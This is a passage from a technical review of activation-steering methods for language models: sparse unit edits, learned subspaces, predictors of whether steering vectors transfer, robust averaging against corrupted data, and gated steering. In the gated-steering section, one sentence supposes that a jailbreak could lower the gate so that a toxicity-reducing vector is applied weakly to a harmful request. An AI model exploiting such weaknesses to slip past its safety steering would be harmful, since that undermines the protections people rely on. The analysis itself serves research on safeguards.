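DSI used 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. Five instructions were used to set the strength of the edit and another five to test it. When DSI edited as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, it did about as well as recent dense methods. It did as well with 1,024 units, which is roughly half the number of dimensions in the 2-billion-parameter model and a third in the 9-billion-parameter one. With 64 units, it did only about as well as the weaker dense baselines. So DSI's large lead from the twelve tasks disappeared when the dense methods also used optimisation.

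The selected units weren't very specific to their concepts either. In the larger model, the search chose 256 units for each of 150 concepts, and 81 units appeared in more than 80% of these sets, so an average set included at least 65 of the 81. These common units probably do something useful for many kinds of writing. The remaining units reflected meaning to some extent, since concepts with similar sets, such as several about personal struggles, tended to be related.

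### Scaling a hundred activations

Feng and colleagues also argue for small edits. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they changed single entries and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The unedited model scored 70.5%. Steering the whole head with an established method raised accuracy to 73.7%, and changing only entry 84 raised it to 74.5%. Changing some other entries lowered accuracy, and adding two harmful entries to four helpful ones reduced the benefit. They conclude that a dense edit mixes useful changes with harmful ones. However, they tried 32 of the head's 128 entries, and the best of 32 results will look good partly by chance.

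The full method, AUSteer, takes pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each unit's activation is higher with the good answer. A unit whose activation is higher in 90 of 100 pairs gets a score of 0.9. A unit whose activation is lower in 90 of 100 pairs gets the same score, but the edit works in the opposite direction. Counting pairs instead of averaging differences makes units from different layers comparable, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer.

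AUSteer keeps at most 100 units with the highest scores and scales each one:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the unit's activation and γᵢ is a global strength multiplied by the unit's score, with a minus sign if the activation is usually lower in good answers. With γᵢ = 0.5, an activation of 2 rises to 3 and an activation of 0.1 rises to 0.15.

This rule can move negative activations in the wrong direction. If a unit has an activation of −1 with good answers and −2 with bad ones, γᵢ is positive because the activation is higher with good answers. Scaling −2 by 1.5 gives −3, which is further from the good value. The rule therefore works as intended only where a unit's activation is positive, and a change of topic or format could make it negative. Like Steer2Edit, AUSteer loses its effect where the chosen units are inactive.

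Average accuracy over three sets of commonsense questions and two of mathematics problems was:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Difference in means, residual stream | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| SADI, scaled steering of attention heads | 59.5 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| AUSteer, attention heads | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| AUSteer, feed-forward blocks | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

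The better version of AUSteer beat the difference in means by 2.6 to 2.9 points in each model. Picking the better version after seeing the results inflates this margin slightly. Feng and colleagues also took some of the other methods' figures from earlier papers.

A test on Gemma suggests that this lead comes more from the scaling than from the small number of units. When Feng and colleagues kept AUSteer's selection but added a fixed amount to each unit, average accuracy fell from 83.96% to 82.05%, which removes about two thirds of the lead over the difference in means. The choice of units still mattered, since random ones gave only 79.08%, less than a point above the unedited model. Both DSI and AUSteer combine a sparse edit with a second advantage that the dense vector lacks, and this second advantage accounts for much of their lead.

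Feng and colleagues tested how well the method generalises by applying it to other models, such as Llama-2-13B and Gemma-2-27B, rather than by changing the inputs.

### Learned subspaces and raw dimensions

Mueller and colleagues isolate the choice of units better, because they train different representations with the same objective. They use the kind of copying test that Wu and colleagues applied to price questions. In 17 + 25 = 42, the last digits add up to 12, so a person would carry a 1, while in 30 + 47 there is no carry. If some part of the model's activations stores the carried digit, copying that part from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

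The comparison covers several ways of choosing what to copy. Distributed alignment search learns a subspace, defined by a set of perpendicular directions, that makes the copying test succeed on training examples. A second method learns a mask that selects either some of the raw dimensions or features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest method copies the whole vector.

The table gives the percentage of successful copies in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

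| Information | Learned subspace | Raw dimensions | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| A city's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Position of the right answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| The right answer's letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
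| The carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The learned subspace did best on average in every row, but its lead over raw dimensions was only 3 to 7 points. Autoencoder features did worse than raw dimensions, though in Gemma-2 they were sometimes a point better at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe them as no improvement.

The learned subspace had a larger advantage on simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, which had only about 100 examples. It reached 91% at the best layer for locating the position of the right answer in Llama, compared with 73% for raw dimensions. But raw dimensions scored higher on the carried digit in Gemma-2, at 43% compared with 35%, though Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results on this task to be at chance.

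A set of raw dimensions spans a subspace aligned with the axes. A search over all subspaces can in principle find it, so a large enough learned subspace should never do worse in training. A small lead for the learned subspace suggests that the axes are a better starting point than the argument about rotation implies. But the raw dimensions here belong to the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how feed-forward neurons would compare.

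The questions about cities also test side effects. If the continent is copied from the model's run on Tokyo into its run on Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. Half of the prompts ask about the copied attribute and half about another one. An edit that changed nothing would score about 50%, so the 58% score for a city's country is only about 8 points better than no edit. Copying the whole vector scores poorly because it also copies the other attributes.

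The copying test also differs from steering because it inserts only values taken from real prompts, while a steering vector can push an activation to a value that no prompt would produce. A subspace that passes the copying test may still give bad results when steered with a large vector.

The benchmark includes some variety that could help an edit generalise. Half of the copied values for cities come from prompts that ask about another attribute, and half come from Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. The arithmetic questions use six wordings. But an edit can be trained on this variety, so success doesn't show that it would handle a format it has never seen.

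The clearest test of new inputs uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for this task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. They don't report a separate score for those names in their main comparison of subspaces and raw dimensions. Even a good score on them would be weak evidence about larger shifts, since the sentence pattern, task and language stay the same.

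## Can one predict which steering vectors will carry over, and make more of them do so?

Nobody can test a steering vector on every kind of text, so it would help to predict from the training data or the model itself which vectors will work on new kinds of text. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets of the kind on which Tan and colleagues had found uneven results.

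### Agreement among the training differences

The first experiment built vectors from seven types of prompt. The usual type is a question with one of the two answers filled in. The other six add an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, each with or without a filled-in answer. Every vector was built from 250 questions and tested on 500 plain questions.

Vectors from all seven types moved the model towards the wanted answer on average, and no type was clearly the best. But the model moved the wrong way on 29–43% of the test questions, depending on the type, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Six of the seven types contain instructions or examples that the test questions lack, so this is also a mild test of transfer between formats, and the vectors did about as well on it as on other tests.

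More data would not have helped much, because the averages had already converged. Vectors built from different random samples of 200–500 examples of one prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, but many still steered badly.

To explain why some datasets steer better than others, Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference of each training pair with the finished vector. The geometry is simple if every difference dᵢ has length 1. Let c be the average cosine between two different pairs, and m the mean of all N differences. Then

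‖m‖² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)c

The average dot product of the dᵢ with m is also ‖m‖², so their average cosine with m is ‖m‖, which is close to √c when N is large. For c = 0.8, the average cosine is 0.89, an angle of about 27°. For c = 0.1, it is 0.32, or about 72°, so m poorly describes almost every pair it came from.

With few pairs, this measure overstates how well the differences agree. Five unrelated differences have an average cosine of √(1/5) = 0.45 with their own mean, which is higher than the value for 250 pairs with an average pairwise cosine of c = 0.1. Comparisons should therefore use datasets of the same size or the pairwise cosines themselves.

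Braun and colleagues found larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs where the differences agreed. The larger effects may come partly from vector length. The mean of unit differences has a length of about √c, and most of their experiments used a steering strength of 1, so a vector from disagreeing pairs would shift the activations less. Length less easily explains why there were fewer anti-steerable inputs, since lengthening a vector doesn't usually change the sign of a small effect.

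They also measured how well the training activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the root mean square of the two groups' standard deviations. Suppose both groups are normally distributed, with means of 1 and −1. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and a threshold at zero sorts 98% of examples correctly. If each has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the threshold sorts 69% correctly. Higher d′ was associated with better steering, but also with more agreement between the pairs, so the two measures are not independent warnings of poor steering.

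In his longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. Low agreement fits this explanation, but it would also appear if the training questions were a poor sample of the behaviour, a possibility that the shorter paper leaves open.

Neither measure has been shown to work on shifted inputs. Braun and colleagues checked them for only one prompt type, on held-out questions from the same datasets. A confound shared by all the training pairs would raise both scores. Comparing the old vector with the differences within a few labelled pairs from the new text might be more informative, but these experiments didn't include that comparison. Tan and colleagues did study changed prompts, and found that vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both.

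### Prediction from the model's output scores

A model's final step converts h into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to h at an earlier layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses it to count how often the right next word, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", already has the highest score at a given layer.

The main test used 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. For each concept, Billa chose one answer as the target and subtracted the mean activation for prompts with the other answer from the mean for prompts with the target. He then added this difference to the activations for prompts with the other answer and measured how much the probability of the target rose. A concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest rise, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 in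 five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Many of these concepts had near-zero accuracy and hardly responded to steering, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in the two models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and 0.84–0.93 in the other three. The measure seems most useful for ruling out concepts that are unlikely to respond to steering.

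A vector added in a late layer contributes roughly its own token scores to the output, so steering fails when those scores don't favour the target word, even if the accuracy is moderate. For even and odd numbers, Gemma-2-2B had an accuracy of 0.27, but the steering direction gave more than 13,000 other tokens higher scores than "odd", and the probability barely changed.

The measure can also be used to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where the accuracy peaked achieved over 99% of the best possible effect for four of five broader groups of tasks. But always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79–100% across the five groups, so a fixed rule would have done nearly as well.

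A trained classifier's accuracy did not help identify which layer to steer. The classifier identified the target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. This is consistent with the finding about d′, because the classifier could use any direction in 2,304 dimensions, while d′ measures separation along the steering vector itself. Braun and colleagues also compared behaviours at one layer rather than comparing layers.

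Billa also grouped the prompts on which steering failed, using measurements of the model's activations:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the measurements look like | Billa's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | h points away from the steering vector | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Like a success | 10–35% | Same as for prompts that worked | The right word ranks second to fifth |
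| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes alter the output a lot | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The output hardly responds to changes | The model doesn't process the prompt |

The interpretation of the largest group is doubtful. The vector is added to prompts whose right answer isn't the target, and it is computed by subtracting the activations on those prompts from the activations on target prompts. Many of those prompts would therefore have activations that point away from the vector whether or not the model knows the answer. The second group is a problem for prediction because none of the measurements distinguishes it from the successful cases.

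Billa validated the predictor on different models but not on new inputs. Accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a correlation of 0.85, which makes it possible to screen vectors with little compute. But Billa applied each vector to prompts that had also helped to build it. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18, so a score from one format may be a poor guide to another. One could recompute the accuracy on new prompts in a single pass, but whether it would then predict transfer is an open question.

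### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

Even a vector that works need not be the direction the model itself uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small edit αv changes the output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each entry of h. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

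J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Suppose h has three entries and the output ignores the third. Then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although the angle between them is 79°.

Transfer is difficult because J depends on the prompt. If a new kind of text makes one output score depend on the third entry with a weight of 0.5, the second vector changes that score by an extra 2.5, and the two vectors no longer have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof covers all prompts only if the same v₀ has no effect on the model's output for any of them.

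They therefore tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The additions changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

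Venkatesh and Kurapath saw no breakdown after a change of topic or genre and concluded that the equivalence persists. But they describe the differences in this experiment as moderate. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the differences reached about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt, so those vectors weren't equivalent by the paper's own threshold of 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

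The raw output scores also show larger differences. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 54–105% as much as the steering vector had. So the vectors affected the measured trait similarly but the rest of the output quite differently, which could matter for side effects.

Another comparison used vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors may be equivalent despite pointing in such different directions, or neither may have had much effect.

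Still, many different vectors can succeed on the original inputs, and some of them may fail on other text. When Braun and colleagues compared prompt types, vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 steered about equally well. Testing on several kinds of text would rule out more vectors than testing on a larger sample of one kind.

### Signals that can be read but not written

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where information could be read from a model's activations but steering didn't work. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small text grid, and it reasoned in writing before each move. A trained readout used the activations at the last 12 tokens of this reasoning to predict how settled the model was on one move. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with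 0.64 for predictions from the length of the reasoning alone.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by editing the same activations. A vector associated with the intended move produced it in 3.6% of cases, as did a random vector of equal length. Copying a low-dimensional part of the activations from a run that favoured another move never produced that move. Copying all the activations at the 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

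Text was far more effective. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct switched the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

However, the readout detected how settled the model was, while the edit had to change which move it preferred, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit can't produce a preference for "left" that a readout can detect. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering vector known to work in this model, so they couldn't confirm that their procedure could succeed. The edit applied to only 12 tokens of the model's written reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens, so the model could still draw on the rest when it chose a move. The experiment used a single grid layout and didn't test distribution shift.

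### Averages that resist bad training data

Errors in the training examples distort a steering vector computed as a difference in means. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs for six behaviours and measured how much this harmed steering in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering usually tolerated corruption of 10–20% of the pairs.

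Simple arithmetic explains some of this tolerance. If a share p of the pairs has its labels swapped, the average becomes

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

When 20% of the labels are swapped, the steering vector keeps its direction but only 60% of its length, and a larger steering strength would compensate. Anderson and colleagues also found that swapped labels and random text mainly shortened the vectors.

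Pairs taken from another behaviour are worse because they change the vector's direction. Suppose the intended behaviour's vector v and the other behaviour's vector w have equal length and a cosine of −0.67, as two of the tested behaviours did. Replacing 30% of the pairs gives 0.7v + 0.3w. This vector still has a cosine of 0.91 with v, so steering would seem to work, but its cosine with w has risen from −0.67 to −0.31. In the experiments, such pairs often weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the other one.

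The remedy replaces the ordinary mean with Lee and Valiant's estimator, which gives less weight to points far from the centre. For example, nine values of 1 and one of 11 have a mean of 2, but giving the 11 a tenth of the usual weight lowers the mean to 1.11. When up to 30% of the pairs were random or mislabelled, using this estimator for each group's mean made the vectors perform nearly as well as clean ones. It also mostly worked against injected behaviours that point the other way.

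The robust estimator was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples were mixed into wealth-seeking data, it moved the vector closer to power-seeking because it gave less weight to the wealth-seeking examples. It needs little computation, since one computes the average only once, and it hardly changes vectors built from clean data. Most other robust estimators did little better than the ordinary mean.

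Anderson and colleagues tested on questions from the original datasets, so the benefit under distribution shift is unknown. A robust mean won't remove a confound present in all the pairs, because such a confound isn't an outlier. The method could even hurt transfer. If someone adds 10% Hindi pairs to English training data so that the vector works in both languages, the estimator may discount the Hindi pairs as errors. Le and Le took the opposite approach, adding variety to the average by building vectors from adversarially reworded questions.

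### Steering only when an input calls for it

A fixed vector pushes every input, including those that need no change. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation. For a steering vector the edit becomes

h ← h + g(h)αv

To reduce toxic language, one method trains a logistic regression at each layer to tell toxic text from ordinary text. It uses the estimated probability of toxicity as a gate that scales the steering vector, so a token with a gate of 0.9 gets 90% of the vector and one with 0.05 gets almost none.

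Earlier methods adapt the steering strength differently. CAST turns steering on or off by comparing an activation's similarity score with a threshold. MERA scales the strength by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that leaves protected inputs nearly unchanged, but its number of parameters grows with the square of the activation's dimension, so it can overfit when examples are few. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gate reduced toxicity with less loss of general performance than these three methods, and that it improved this trade-off for several existing steering methods.

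At run time, the method requires one dot product per token and layer, about 8,200 operations for an activation with 4,096 entries. It takes more effort to build the control set, which has to represent the text that steering should leave unchanged.

A gate addresses the kind of side effect that Goyal and Daumé found, where a vector for following a passage also made the model follow irrelevant ones. But the gate is itself a classifier, and its value can be too low or too high on new text. If a jailbreak lowers the gate on a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.2, the vector is applied at less than a quarter of the strength it would otherwise have had, whereas a fixed vector would still apply at full strength. If the gate is too high on harmless text, the side effects return.

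The regression's training data already differs in two ways from its input in use. The regression is trained on activations averaged over whole texts but applied to single tokens, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic. It is also trained on unsteered activations, although in use earlier layers may have steered its input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the second mismatch is mild, since text that earlier layers have moved away from toxicity is steered less strongly. When a layer's regression classifies poorly, its output stays near 0.5 and every input is steered at about half strength, so they suggest skipping such layers as the cautious option.

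### Using these methods for neuron edits

Most of these ideas also apply to neurons, though these papers tested them only on vectors. The count that Feng and colleagues used to choose units is a one-neuron version of agreement between pairs, though they didn't use it to predict which edits would transfer. Billa's reasoning about token scores applies to any neuron in a late layer, because one can check which words its output vector wⱼ makes more likely.

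Robust averaging is easier for individual neurons than for steering vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. *CLaS-Bench* edits language-specific neurons by setting each to its average activation. Since each activation is a single number, taking the median is enough to limit the effect of a minority of bad examples.

A gate could multiply the change to a neuron just as it multiplies a steering vector:

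aⱼ ← aⱼ + g(h)δ

Ablating a neuron does nothing where the neuron is inactive, so ablation already works like a crude gate. But a neuron that contributes to several features may also be active on text where the behaviour needs no correction.
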